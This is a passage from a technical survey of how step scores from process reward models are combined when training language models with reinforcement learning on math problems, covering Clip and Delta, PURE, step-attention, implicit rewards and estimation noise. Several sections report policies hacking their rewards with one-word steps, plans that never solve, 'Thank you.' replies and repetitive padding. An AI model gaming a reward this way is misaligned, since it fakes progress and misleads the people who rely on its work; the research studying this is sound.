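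The reward models stayed fixed throughout, although both provers became weaker than the policy within a few updates. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked better for both policies. The gains are large by the standards of 2024, but they come from one group's work with one family of models on one dataset, and the policies wrote at most 512 tokens per solution.

### Clip and Delta

Something close to the restatement example has happened in real training. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with PPO, adding a process reward model's step scores to a verifiable reward. Because the training code summed these positive scores, the policy learned to write many very short steps, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. On one question about the tenth term of a sequence, empty steps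 such as "Solve" scored above 0.9, and the return reached 146.42.

Gao and colleagues propose two changes to the step scores, which a designer can use separately or together:

- *Clip* replaces each score r with the lower of r − c and 0, where c is a threshold. With c = 0.7, a score of 0.98 becomes 0 and a score of 0.20 becomes −0.50. Extra steps can no longer add reward, though a policy can still avoid penalties by writing fewer steps.
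- *Delta* replaces each score with that score minus the next one. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score.

Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. An earlier step therefore gets a negative reward when the next step scores higher. With scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, the step rewards are −0.1, −0.3, 0.9 and 0. Summing the rewards from each step onward gives process returns of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0, so each step except the last gets its own score as its return, plus the verifiable reward. Delta undoes the summation that standard training code performs, so a step's return no longer grows with the number of steps after it.

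Delta is still closely related to the method of Setlur and colleagues. Its returns differ from theirs by α times the success rate before the step, which is the same for every next step. With the same reward model and α, the two methods therefore update the policy in the same direction on average, except at the last step. Gao and colleagues trained their reward model on hard labels from eight completions by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, so their prover was in effect a best-of-8 version of that model.

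The table shows accuracy on MATH for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, first when it always writes its most likely next token (greedy) and then when it samples:

| Training reward | Greedy | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| With unmodified step scores, first epoch | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| With Clip | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| With Delta | 30.7 | 28.0 |
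| With Clip and Delta | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The Clip and Delta rules both stopped the collapse, but they improved accuracy only slightly over the verifiable reward alone. Across six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using the two rules together changed greedy accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points and raised sampling accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

These gains are far smaller than the 7% Setlur and colleagues report. The weight on the process reward may be part of the reason. Gao and colleagues gave the verifiable reward a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, which corresponds to α = 0.2. Setlur and colleagues used α = 5 for their smaller policy and α = 3 for the larger one. The experiments also differed in their models, provers and training algorithms, so a direct test of the weight's effect would have to vary α alone.

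### Ratios of success rates

A 0.1 drop in the success rate is a larger proportional loss from 0.15 than from 0.9. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) therefore divides the success rate after a step by the success rate before it. It labels the step 1 if this ratio is at least 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The labelled steps are training data for a reward model that writes out its reasoning and runs code before judging a step.

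In the four-step example, the ratios are 1.25, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.11, so every step gets the label 1. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 has a ratio of 0.89 and also gets a 1, but a drop from 0.15 to 0.05 has a ratio of 0.33 and gets a 0. The rule also catches mistakes that hard labels miss. If a step lowers the success rate from 0.9 to 0.5, the hard label is still 1 because some completions succeed, but the ratio is 0.56, so the step gets a 0 under this rule.

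These labels mark seriously harmful steps. They don't reward progress as the raw changes do, since a restatement, with a ratio of 1, gets the same label as a breakthrough. Zhao and colleagues tried requiring a ratio above 1, which would exclude restatements, but found it worked poorly.

Estimation error may be one reason to set the threshold at 0.8 rather than 1. Suppose the true success rate is 0.5 both before and after a harmless step. The estimated ratio of the two rates falls below 0.8 about 31% of the time with eight completions for each estimate, and about 10% of the time with 64. A threshold of 1 would reject harmless steps far more often. Zhao and colleagues sampled 32 to 128 completions per step, with the most for the hardest problems. They also discarded every solution where a judge model's verdict differed from any of the labels, which removed about half of the data.

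### Step rewards from an outcome model

Yuan and colleagues obtain step rewards without sampling any completions from partial solutions. They train a language model, π_θ, only on whether whole solutions are right or wrong, and compare it with a fixed *reference model*, π_ref. The reward for a whole solution y is defined as

r(y) = (1/η) × ln(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)).

The paper writes β for 1/η. A solution has a high reward if training made it more likely than it is under the reference model. This definition leads to step rewards as follows:

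1. Both models generate text one token at a time, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum over tokens. Let q_t be the part of r(y) that has accumulated by the end of step t.
2. Then exp(η × r(y)) is exp(η × q_t) times the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the rest of the solution.
3. Average this over all the ways π_ref might continue from step t. The average of the second factor is the sum of π_ref × (π_θ/π_ref), which is the sum of π_θ over all continuations, or 1.
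4. The mean of exp(η × r) is therefore exp(η × q_t), so q_t = (1/η) × ln of the mean of exp(η × r).

The running sum is thus exactly the soft-max over completions from the reference model, although nobody has sampled those completions. The reward for step t is q_t − q_{t−1}, which is (1/η) times the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities for that step alone. (The paper's printed formula for this difference also includes the previous step's term, which does not belong there.)

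If π_θ is the regularised optimum and π_ref is the initial policy, these step rewards are the changes in ER-PRM's soft-max labels. In the earlier example with η = 2, a position has a label of 0.477 and the two possible next steps have labels of 0.717 and 0, so the changes are +0.240 and −0.477. The initial policy chooses the better step 50% of the time and the optimum chooses it 80.7% of the time. Half the logarithm of 0.807/0.5 is +0.24, which matches the change in label for that step.

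The derivation holds for any two language models, trained or not, so it doesn't show that the step rewards are accurate. Each one is exactly the change in the soft-max of the model's own reward r, but r may be a poor measure of whether a solution is good. The running sum starts at 0 for every problem, however hard, so it measures progress since the start rather than the chance of success.

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and setting η to 20. They tested them by choosing among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from three policies, and scored each solution by its lowest step reward, which here is its sharpest fall or smallest rise. The sum would simply have returned the outcome reward. Average accuracy on MATH-500 depended on the training objective:

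| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Implicit, DPO | 50.4 |
| Implicit, NCA | 49.4 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy | 48.4 |
| Implicit, KTO | 45.7 |
| Math-Shepherd's method on the same data | 47.8 |

DPO, the best of the four objectives, learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. Cross-entropy learns from single solutions, and it still helped when each problem had only one solution. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not consistently help.

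Leaving out the reference model when scoring solutions had almost no effect on accuracy, which fits the theory less well. Yuan and colleagues point out that the derivation still holds if the reference model gives every token the same probability. But the soft-max would then run over completions made of random tokens, so the derivation would no longer explain why the scores are useful. The Llama model without reward training averaged 45.8%, which suggests that part of the signal was just the probability a good model gives each step.

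These experiments use a fixed reward model to select solutions. A later method, PRIME, keeps updating the implicit reward model while the policy trains.

### Noise in the differences

The main objection to rewarding changes is that the difference between two noisy estimates is usually noisier than either one. Near a success rate of 0.5, an estimate from eight completions has a standard error of 0.18. The difference between two such independent estimates has a standard error of 0.25, but useful steps often change the success rate by only 0.1. If a step raises the true rate from 0.5 to 0.6, the estimated rate will still fall about a quarter of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.05 would take about 200 completions at each point.

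One answer is to sample more completions. Setlur and colleagues used 20 per partial solution and collected over 300,000 labelled partial solutions for each policy. They found that it is better to cover more solutions when the budget is small, and to sample more completions from each point when it is large. They also concentrated the sampling on wrong solutions that started well, following each one up to the first step from which no completion succeeded. But even with 20 completions, the estimates would show the rise from 0.5 to 0.6 as a fall about a fifth of the time.

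A learned reward model also smooths the labels, because it fits one function to many similar steps. Its remaining errors may partly cancel in the difference between consecutive scores. If the model overestimates the success rate by 0.2 at every step of a problem, the changes between steps are still correct. When the errors in two consecutive scores have the same variance, the difference is less noisy than a single score if the correlation between the errors is above 0.5. Errors that affect only one step, such as a high score for an unfamiliar phrase, don't cancel.

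Choosing a best-of-K prover doesn't remove the noise. Setlur and colleagues compute the prover's success rate from the policy's estimated success rate, so the formula magnifies a small error in that estimate by about the same factor as a small true change. Implicit rewards avoid sampling completions, but they depend on how well the model learned to judge whole solutions.

Setlur and colleagues tested whether their combined reward or the learned success rate alone better predicted if the policy would finish a solution correctly. The combined reward made fewer errors at every step, especially the early steps. An exact success rate would be the best possible predictor, so this result also shows that the learned success rates were inexact.

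*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on assigning credit to parts of a model's output. It treats learned step scores as proxies until they are checked against actual continuations, and it recommends repeating nominally identical runs to measure the noise. For progress rewards, this means estimating the success rate from the same partial solution twice. If the two estimates typically differ by 0.2, a measured change of 0.1 is little evidence that a step helped.

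## Which combining rules hold up in reinforcement learning

Training pushes a policy towards whatever raises its combined score, so a rule that works well for choosing among a fixed policy's solutions can fail when used for training. Researchers disagree about whether the cause is the combining rule or the reward model. Cheng and colleagues call summation the main source of reward hacking with process reward models. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if the reward model rewards steps that look plausible instead of steps that are valid, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

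A policy can hack a combined reward even if the reward model judges the correctness of every step perfectly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a combined reward as open to hacking if its best policy does worse on the true goal than some policy it ranks lower. That definition covers several rewards for one response, but it also applies to rewards for several steps. With perfect correctness scores, the sum is highest for a solution that makes correct remarks for as long as possible. The minimum is highest for any text without a mistake, including one that stops before the answer. Neither rule requires the policy to solve the problem.

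### The 2023 comparison

*Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (Pan, Lialin and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, product, maximum and minimum as rules for combining step scores in PPO. The policy was OPT-1.3B, a small language model that had been fine-tuned on worked solutions, and it trained on problems from GSM8K and MATH. A 300-million-parameter reward model, trained on PRM800K, scored the steps, and the policy received the combined score as a single reward at the end of each solution. A fifth run used an outcome reward model of the same size.

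The maximum did best on the easy problems of GSM8K, raising accuracy by a third relative to the starting policy, while the mean and the minimum lowered it. On the harder problems of MATH, all four rules for combining step scores lowered accuracy, and the outcome model did best, with a relative gain of about 18%. These results are nearly the reverse of the best-of-N results, in which the maximum was one of the two worst rules.

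The experiment is weak evidence for any ranking of the rules. The text gives only a few absolute accuracies, between 0.5% and 2.6%, all from side experiments with the product. If the policy started near 3% on the roughly 500 MATH problems, a relative gain of 18% is about three more correct answers. The runs also differed in batch size (from 126 to 160), and the value function's learning rate was half as large in the maximum and minimum runs as in the other two. The team also capped rewards at 0.7. If the cap applied to the combined score, every solution with at least one step above 0.7 earned the same reward under the maximum, which left few differences in reward for the policy to learn from. That might explain how the maximum avoided the damage on GSM8K, but not why it improved accuracy there.

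The outcome model's labels recorded whether a solution contained any wrong step, not whether its final answer was right. If the step scores had been accurate, the minimum step score would have given almost the same reward. Yet the outcome model produced the largest gain on MATH, while the minimum produced a loss. If that difference is real, it came from errors in the step scores or from the training settings, not from judging a solution by its weakest step.

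### PURE's training runs

Cheng and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025 with PURE, their method for training on the lowest step score. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point above the Qwen team's model with human labels. They then trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Each update used eight solutions to each of 64 problems. The penalty for departing from the initial policy had a coefficient of 0.001, or η = 1,000, so it barely restrained the policy.

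Each model was trained separately with three kinds of reward: step scores only, a verifiable reward only, and step scores on every problem plus a verifiable reward on a random tenth of them. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems.

| Base model | Before training | Step scores | Verifiable reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
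| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone did about as well as training on the verifiable reward, without using any of the known answers. However, the reward model may already have learned from worked solutions to some of these problems, because PRM800K also consists of solutions to MATH problems. On MATH-500, the runs with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to reach the accuracy of the run with the verifiable reward, even though the runs on step scores alone used half the learning rate. Each update takes more compute, though, because a 7-billion-parameter reward model has to score every solution.

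The team saved a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 50 updates, and all of these accuracies come from the best one. They show the policy's peak performance but not what happened afterwards. A developer without known answers to check against would also find it hard to tell which checkpoint is best.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average of 53.3 with the mixed reward depends heavily on AMC23, a set of only 40 problems. On that set, the model scored 82.5% with the mixed reward and 60.0% with each of the other two, a difference of nine problems. On the other four sets, it averaged 46.0 with the mixed reward, 45.4 with step scores and 45.3 with the verifiable reward. For the other two base models, the mixed reward still led by about 2.5 points without AMC23, so a few known answers probably do help, but by less than the 53.3 average suggests.

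### Summation with few and many known answers

When ordinary summation replaced the minimum on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at around step 25, both with step scores alone and with known answers for a tenth of the problems. By step 80, average accuracy had dropped to about 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. With the minimum, both kinds of run stayed stable for more than 200 steps.

The evidence on summation is mixed. The team's training records, published as *Logs of PURE*, include a run that the paper leaves out. With known answers for all 8,000 problems, summation also trained stably and reached a slightly higher average than the minimum did.

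| Problems with known answers | Minimum | Minimum, without AMC23 | Summation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3 | 45.4 | collapsed |
| 80 | 48.3 | 44.1 | not reported |
| 800 | 53.3 | 46.0 | collapsed |
| 8,000 | 50.9 | 45.6 | 51.2 |

Summation thus failed only when most of the reward came from the reward model. When every problem had a verifiable reward, that reward made up for summation's faults, and the choice of rule made no visible difference. But Gao and colleagues' policy collapsed under summation even though every problem had a verifiable reward, perhaps because their step scores were never negative.

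The collapse at step 25 doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule either, because summation also changes the size of the reward. Ten steps scored 0.5 each give the first step a return of 5 under summation and 0.5 under the minimum, while a right answer adds at most 1. With 800 known answers, the step scores could therefore outweigh the verifiable reward under summation but not under the minimum. This can't explain the collapse with step scores alone, where there was no verifiable reward.

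PURE's baseline may have contributed to both collapses. It averages the other solutions' process returns over the maximum length of 8,192 tokens instead of their actual length, so for solutions of 800 tokens it removes only about a tenth of the average return. If most step scores are positive, summation then makes almost every sampled step more likely, good or bad, especially the early ones. Cheng and colleagues report no summation run with a baseline matched to the solutions' length. They also report no run that combines step scores by their mean, which would have kept the return small without singling out the worst step.

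One of PURE's side experiments comes close to testing the mean. PURE's temperature T controls how strongly the weights favour the lowest score. At T = 1, with scores between −1 and 1, the largest weight is at most 7.4 times the smallest, so the total is closer to a mean than to a minimum. A Qwen2.5-7B policy trained this way for 230 training steps averaged 42.8%, up from 38.6% before training. This suggests that keeping the total from growing with the number of reasoning steps prevents an early collapse, whether or not the total tracks the worst step. The evidence is thin because it comes from a different base model, the 42.8% may again be from a best checkpoint, and the table's row for T = 0.1, though labelled as the mixed reward, is identical to the main results for step scores alone.

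### Three failures and their causes

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their policies learned to exploit the rewards.

Summing step rewards can teach a policy to think without solving. One policy trained this way answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed steps, such as "Convert Cotangent Terms to Tangent Terms", and never put in a number. The high scores for these planning steps weren't exactly wrong, because a sensible plan contains no mistake. The failure comes mainly from summation, which would cause it even if every step were scored perfectly for correctness.

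One-step answers came from a different baseline, which the team tried and dropped. It subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step from each remaining step of a new solution. Suppose the others have six steps and a total reward of 0.6, so the baseline is 0.1 per step. A new solution with the same total gets 0.5 at its first step if it is written as one step, and −0.6 if it is written as twelve. The policy therefore learned to avoid the blank lines that separate steps. In one example, it wrote a whole geometry solution as a single step and gave a length as √545 when the correct value was 30. The problem had little to do with the minimum or the reward model, and changing the baseline fixed it.

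When trained on step scores alone, the policy eventually gave responses such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, even when the scores were combined by taking their minimum. This happened in every run that used only step scores. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B it began at training step 270, when the process reward rose while the verifiable reward, which the team logged but didn't train on, fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to the reward model, which scores each step from the text up to that point and so can't detect when a harmless opening such as "Thank you." is the whole response.

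The combining rule also contributes to the empty answers. Under a minimum, each further step risks a low score, so the safest policy is to stop at once. Summation would instead encourage padding, because a one-line reply gives up all the reward that later steps could add. Labels of future success wouldn't automatically help, because a model that continues from "Thank you." may go on to solve the problem. The reward model's input would also have to mark where the text ends. Cheng and colleagues' remedy was to use the verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems. They also suggest reward models that write out a judgement of the whole response.

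A fourth collapse, with a different source, occurred when the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixed reward with the step scores doubled. Long, repetitive solutions had been common among the wrong answers for some time without doing harm. At step 361, some of them began to end in right answers, so the answer checker rewarded them, and the policy collapsed within five updates. Giving such solutions a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the policy switched to repeating itself in slightly different words, which the repetition detector missed. PRM800K contains no text of this kind, so the reward model hadn't learned to give it low scores. No rule for combining step scores would have prevented this collapse, since the reward for repetition came partly from the verifiable reward.

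### Alternatives to the minimum

*VeriGate* argues for keeping summation because, when one number represents the whole solution, a single biased step score can distort the reward for every step. The method therefore credits each step with the sum of the step rewards from that step onward, treating a strong continuation as further evidence that the step was useful. It also gates the step scores with a verifier, which is consistent with the finding that summation can work when supported by known answers.

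The effect of summation also depends on the scale of the scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the step reward is the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct, so the sum of the rewards is the logarithm of the product rule's score. These rewards are never positive, so padding an answer with extra steps can't raise its total. The same is true of Clip, which caps each step score at 0. Under both methods, however, an empty answer gets the highest possible total, 0. The advice to "stop summation" is therefore good for positive scores but less clearly so for others.

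*Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) objects to the minimum for a different reason, arguing that it overemphasises detours. Recent reasoning models often try an approach, notice that it fails and start again. Such a solution contains a bad step but doesn't depend on it, so the usual reason for taking the minimum no longer applies. A policy trained on the minimum would learn not to try anything it might have to abandon.

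Their rule replaces the minimum with a weighted average:

1. Limit each step's score to between 0 and 1, and add a bonus of 1/√k to the score of step k. The first step gets 1, the second 0.71 and the third 0.58. Call the result Q_k.
2. For each step i, average all the original scores, giving step j a weight proportional to exp(Q_i × Q_j / T), with T = 0.3.
3. Average the results over all i, and divide by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.718.

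This resembles the attention mechanism inside language models, hence the name *step-attention*. The weights lean towards high scores and early steps, the opposite of PURE's. The three solutions from the start of this report show how much that matters:

| Solution | Minimum | Step-attention before the length divisor | Step-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.47 |
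| B (four steps of 0.7) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| C (twenty steps of 0.93) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.30 |

The order is exactly reversed, and solution C comes last only because of its length. In solution A, the doubtful third step gets about 1% of the weight and the first step 73%. If the third step is a harmless detour, this is the weighting the designers wanted. If it is a mistake that makes the answer wrong, the step scores barely reflect it, and only the verifiable reward can account for it.

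Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model using GRPO, an algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average reward for solutions to the same problem. They tested five combining rules: the minimum, mean, maximum, step-attention, and step-attention without the bonus for early steps. Accuracy rose under all five, though only slightly under the maximum. The model learned faster and ended with higher accuracy under both versions of step-attention than under the minimum, mean, or maximum, and the version with the bonus did slightly better. Late in training, solutions became shorter under step-attention but kept getting longer under the three simpler rules.

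These runs don't show that attention weights are better than a minimum. The step-attention rule also includes a length divisor, and shorter responses alone may have helped a policy limited to 4,000 tokens in training. The reward mixed format, answer and step scores in the ratio 1:4:3, so the verifiable reward had the largest weight in every run. That may be why training didn't collapse under any of the rules, just as it didn't in PURE's run with all answers known. A second 1.5-billion-parameter policy, a distilled reasoning model, improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, but the paper compares the rules on the weaker policy.

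Step-attention also reduces a solution to one number. Different sets of scores with the same total then become indistinguishable, a loss of information that *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *profile aliasing*. Solution A and a solution with four steps of 0.75 have the same mean, so training on the mean treats them as equally good. One way to keep more of the pattern is to penalise uneven scores. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a solution into short windows of steps, measures how much the scores vary within each window, and lowers the process score when they vary a lot. It also adds an outcome reward.

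### A change of sign without a reward model

The way training code averages rewards can cause problems even without a learned reward model. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), researchers from Hong Kong Baptist University and Peking University trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve math problems using Python code. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. Every token in an attempt got the same credit, positive if the attempt succeeded and negative if it failed.

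Training code has to average this credit over attempts of different lengths. A *token mean* counts every token equally, so a long attempt has more influence than a short one. A *trajectory mean* first averages within each attempt and then counts all attempts equally. Suppose a correct attempt has 400 tokens, 100 of them in tool calls, and credit +1 per token. A wrong attempt has 2,000 tokens, 400 of them in tool calls, and credit −1 per token. The trajectory mean for tool calls is (100/400 − 400/2,000)/2 = +0.025, which on balance encourages them, while the token mean is (100 − 400)/2,400 = −0.125, which discourages them.

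The two averages differ by the covariance between an attempt's length and its tool credit per token, divided by the mean length. If longer attempts tend to have lower credit per token, the token mean is lower. This was usually the case here because the policy wrote more code after its code failed. It called the tool again 89% of the time after a failed first call, compared with 12% after a successful one, and wrong attempts had more retries.

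Accuracy peaked at 39% at step 200 and fell to 27% by step 500, below the 35% of a policy trained without tools. On average, 69% of tool calls ran successfully before step 200 and 48% afterwards. The trajectory mean of tool credit was positive while the token mean was negative in 109 of the first 200 batches (55%) and 259 of the next 300 (86.3%), or 73.6% of all 500. The averaging rule stayed the same, but its effect changed as the policy's failed attempts grew longer.

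This is the clearest demonstration that a combining rule can reverse a training signal without any error in a reward model. However, the calculation used batches from a single run with the token mean. The team did not repeat the run with the trajectory mean, so nobody knows whether that would have prevented the decline. The team's remedy keeps the token mean and corrects the credit for tool calls directly. Other developers weight attempts equally, as in *Long-MDR* (2026), a system for training research agents.

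*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) provides a smaller example. Its policy proposes ideas for solving a problem, and a second model tries to answer with each idea. One training run rewarded a set of ideas if any attempt succeeded, and the other used a graded success rate. Both rewards came from checked answers. The run with the graded reward learned faster at first but became unstable and collapsed at around step 750. The other run was still stable when it ended at step 750, but it might also have collapsed with more training.

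### Separating the rule from the reward model's errors

PURE's experiments vary the combining rule and the number of known answers, but always use the same reward model. An experiment that separates the two explanations would also have to vary the accuracy of the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) provides part of the design. It uses rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model uses to grade a response. Its control runs keep the checklist and the training algorithm fixed and change only how the verdicts are combined into one reward.

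The missing comparison needs problems whose steps a program can check, such as long calculations or formal proofs. The same initial policy would be trained separately on exact step scores from the program, scores from a learned reward model, and exact scores with random errors added at the learned model's error rate. Each kind of score would be tested with summation, the mean and the minimum. The random errors matter because a policy can't learn to exploit them the way it can exploit a reward model's consistent preference for certain phrases.

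For a fair comparison, the returns under each rule should have the same spread at the start, or summation will act as a stronger reward. The baseline must not depend on the number of steps, and the length penalty, learning rate and batch size must be the same in every run. The researchers should record the true accuracy throughout without training on it, repeat each run with several random seeds, and report when accuracy starts to fall while the reward still rises, since best-checkpoint scores would hide this.

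If summation collapsed at the same point with exact scores as with learned ones, the cause would be the rule itself, whereas if every rule failed only with learned scores, it would be the reward model. More likely, exact correctness scores would still lead to padding under summation and to unfinished solutions under the minimum. Further runs could test this by giving the lowest possible reward to any text without a final answer. If the minimum then remained stable with exact scores but still failed with learned ones, the reward model's errors would explain the remaining failures.

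## Whose success rate a step score should stand for

Even exact step scores would have to be exact about something, and researchers disagree about what that should be. Suppose a policy has two half-finished solutions to the same problem. One is sound but takes a route that is hard to finish. The other contains a slip, which the policy often notices and repairs. The initial policy reaches the right answer 25% of the time from the sound one and 40% of the time from the flawed one. A stronger, unrelated model succeeds 95% and 90% of the time. With η = 2, the possible scores are:

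| What the score stands for | Sound, hard to finish | Contains a slip | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 0 | Sound |
| Success rate of the initial policy | 0.25 | 0.40 | Flawed |
| Success rate of a best-of-4 prover built from it | 0.68 | 0.87 | Flawed |
| Value under the regularised optimum | 0.48 | 0.63 | Flawed |
| Success rate of the regularised optimum | 0.71 | 0.83 | Flawed |
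| Success rate of the unrelated model | 0.95 | 0.90 | Sound |

The four middle rows all derive from the initial policy's success rates, and they give the same order but different numbers. The rows for correctness and the unrelated model give the reverse order.

### What each target is good for

A step's correctness label stays valid when the policy changes, and it is the natural target when someone will rely on the working as well as the answer. Best-of-N evaluation gives little credit for predicting these labels well. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* points out that policies often reach right answers through flawed working, and best-of-N checks only the answers. The weakness of correctness as a target is that a correct step can make no progress toward the answer.

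A step score used to decide how much computation to spend should estimate the current policy's success rate. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) defines a partial solution's success probability under a specific language model, and finds that leading process reward models often overestimate it. The paper uses corrected scores to decide how many solutions to sample for each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, a 95% chance of at least one success takes ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up. That is 5 attempts at p = 0.5 and 11 at p = 0.25. If a score of 0.5 reflects a stronger model's success rate and the current policy's rate is 0.25, five attempts give only a 76% chance. To guard against this, the method estimates a range for the success rate from the policy's own completions and uses the low end to set the number of attempts.

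A prover's success rate is useful for exploration, because it can credit a good approach that the policy can't yet finish. The value under the regularised optimum suits a team that penalises departure from the initial policy and wants to sample its completions only once. This value already includes the improvement expected from training, so it is a poor guide to what the policy can do today.

### Two sources of error

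Once a team has chosen the current policy's success rate as its target, a score can miss it for two reasons. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, separate them with an identity:

score − q_current = (score − q_labelling) + (q_labelling − q_current).

Here q_labelling is the success rate of the policy that wrote the completions used to produce the labels, and q_current is the success rate of the current policy, both starting from the same partial solution. The first bracket is the reward model's error in estimating q_labelling. The second is the difference between the two policies' success rates, which would remain even if the reward model made no error.

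Suppose the score is 0.70, the labelling policy succeeds 60% of the time and the current policy succeeds 35% of the time. The total error is 0.35, of which 0.10 comes from the reward model and 0.25 from the difference between policies. If training then raises the current policy's success rate to 80%, the error from the policy difference becomes −0.20 and the total becomes −0.10. The reward model's overestimate now offsets half of the error from the policy difference, so a small total error doesn't mean that either part is small.

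Qiao and colleagues looked for each part in problems that combine text and images. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on success rates from the InternVL2.5 family of models. On held-out problems from a dataset used in training, the reward model's errors relative to the dataset's labels were spread around zero. The errors were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. Both tests kept the labelling policy the same, so these errors belong to the first part.

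To show the second part, the team measured success rates with a weak 2-billion-parameter model, using 16 completions from each partial solution. The scores were now too high on average, and the bias was larger on MathVision, whose problems the reward model had not been trained on. The team reported these biases only in plots. The MathVision result also mixes both parts, because both the problems and the policy were new. Separating them would have required completions from the labelling policy on the same partial solutions.

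The overestimates also appeared in the main tests, where an 8-billion-parameter model from the later InternVL3 family, rather than the weak model, wrote the completions for four problem sets. The average squared difference between an ordinary reward model's scores and the measured success rates was 0.209, while always answering 0.5 would give at most 0.25. Overestimates made up 93% of the squared error. It is unclear whether the newer model was weaker than the ones that made the labels, so much of this error may belong to the first part.

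The proposed remedy, BayesianPRM, trains 20 small prediction heads on one shared language model and combines their scores for each step. A separate network first gives more weight to the heads that seem most reliable for that step. The method then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−score/0.05), using its score for the step, and rescales the weights. PURE applies the same exponential weighting across the steps of a solution, while BayesianPRM applies it across the 20 scores for a single step.

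| Completions from | Reward model | Squared error | From overestimates | From underestimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Ordinary | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| InternVL3-8B | BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ordinary | 0.249 | 0.222 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | BayesianPRM | 0.221 | 0.165 | 0.056 |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. BayesianPRM reduces the overestimates but roughly doubles the squared error from underestimates, which is worthwhile when scores are mostly too high. In reinforcement learning, the policy should become better than the one used to produce the labels, which makes the second part of the error negative. A method that only lowers scores would then make the error more negative.

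The downward weighting may also not respond to the policy at all. It lowers the score when the heads disagree, but the heads all learned from the same labelling policy and have no information about the current one. If all 20 heads give 0.7, the score stays at 0.7, even when the current policy succeeds half as often. If half give 0.5 and half give 0.9, with equal weights beforehand, the score falls to about 0.5. The weighting did raise best-of-16 accuracy by 0.6 to 1.1 points on each of the four problem sets, but it may have done so mainly by reducing the first part of the error.

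The soft-max and soft-min over completions address only the second part. They give the same label for the initial policy and the regularised optimum when each is matched to the policy that wrote the completions, because the target is now a regularised value instead of a success rate. They can't correct a reward model that overrates unfamiliar wording, because they apply to its training labels, not its predictions.

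### When the choice changes a ranking

*Know What You Don't Know* notes that best-of-N and beam search need only the order of the scores, and that any strictly increasing transformation preserves this order. This reference takes the point further with an argument of its own. If outcomes are either 0 or 1 and p is the success rate from a step, the three ways of combining completions give:

- mean: p
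- soft-max: (1/η) × ln(1 + p × (exp(η) − 1))
- soft-min: −(1/η) × ln(1 − p × (1 − exp(−η)))

All three rise with p, so for one policy and a perfect reward model they rank steps identically. They also rank whole solutions identically if each solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step or its last step, because the same step determines the solution's score under all three, and the order of those steps doesn't change.

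Success rates and soft-max labels can rank solutions differently when step scores are added or averaged. Suppose one solution has success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 after its two steps, and another has 0.45 after both. The mean success rates are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first solution ranks higher. The mean soft-max labels at η = 10 are 0.88 and 0.92, so the second ranks higher. The second solution has the higher minimum with either kind of score.

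Subtraction can reverse an order too. One step raises the success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and another from 0.6 to 0.9. With η = 10, the changes in the three kinds of label are:

| Label | From 0.1 to 0.3 | From 0.6 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Soft-max | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Soft-min | 0.03 | 0.14 |

The soft-max gives more credit for making an unlikely success somewhat likely, while the soft-min gives more credit for removing the last few failures. A team that rewards progress has to decide which kind of improvement it wants to reward more.

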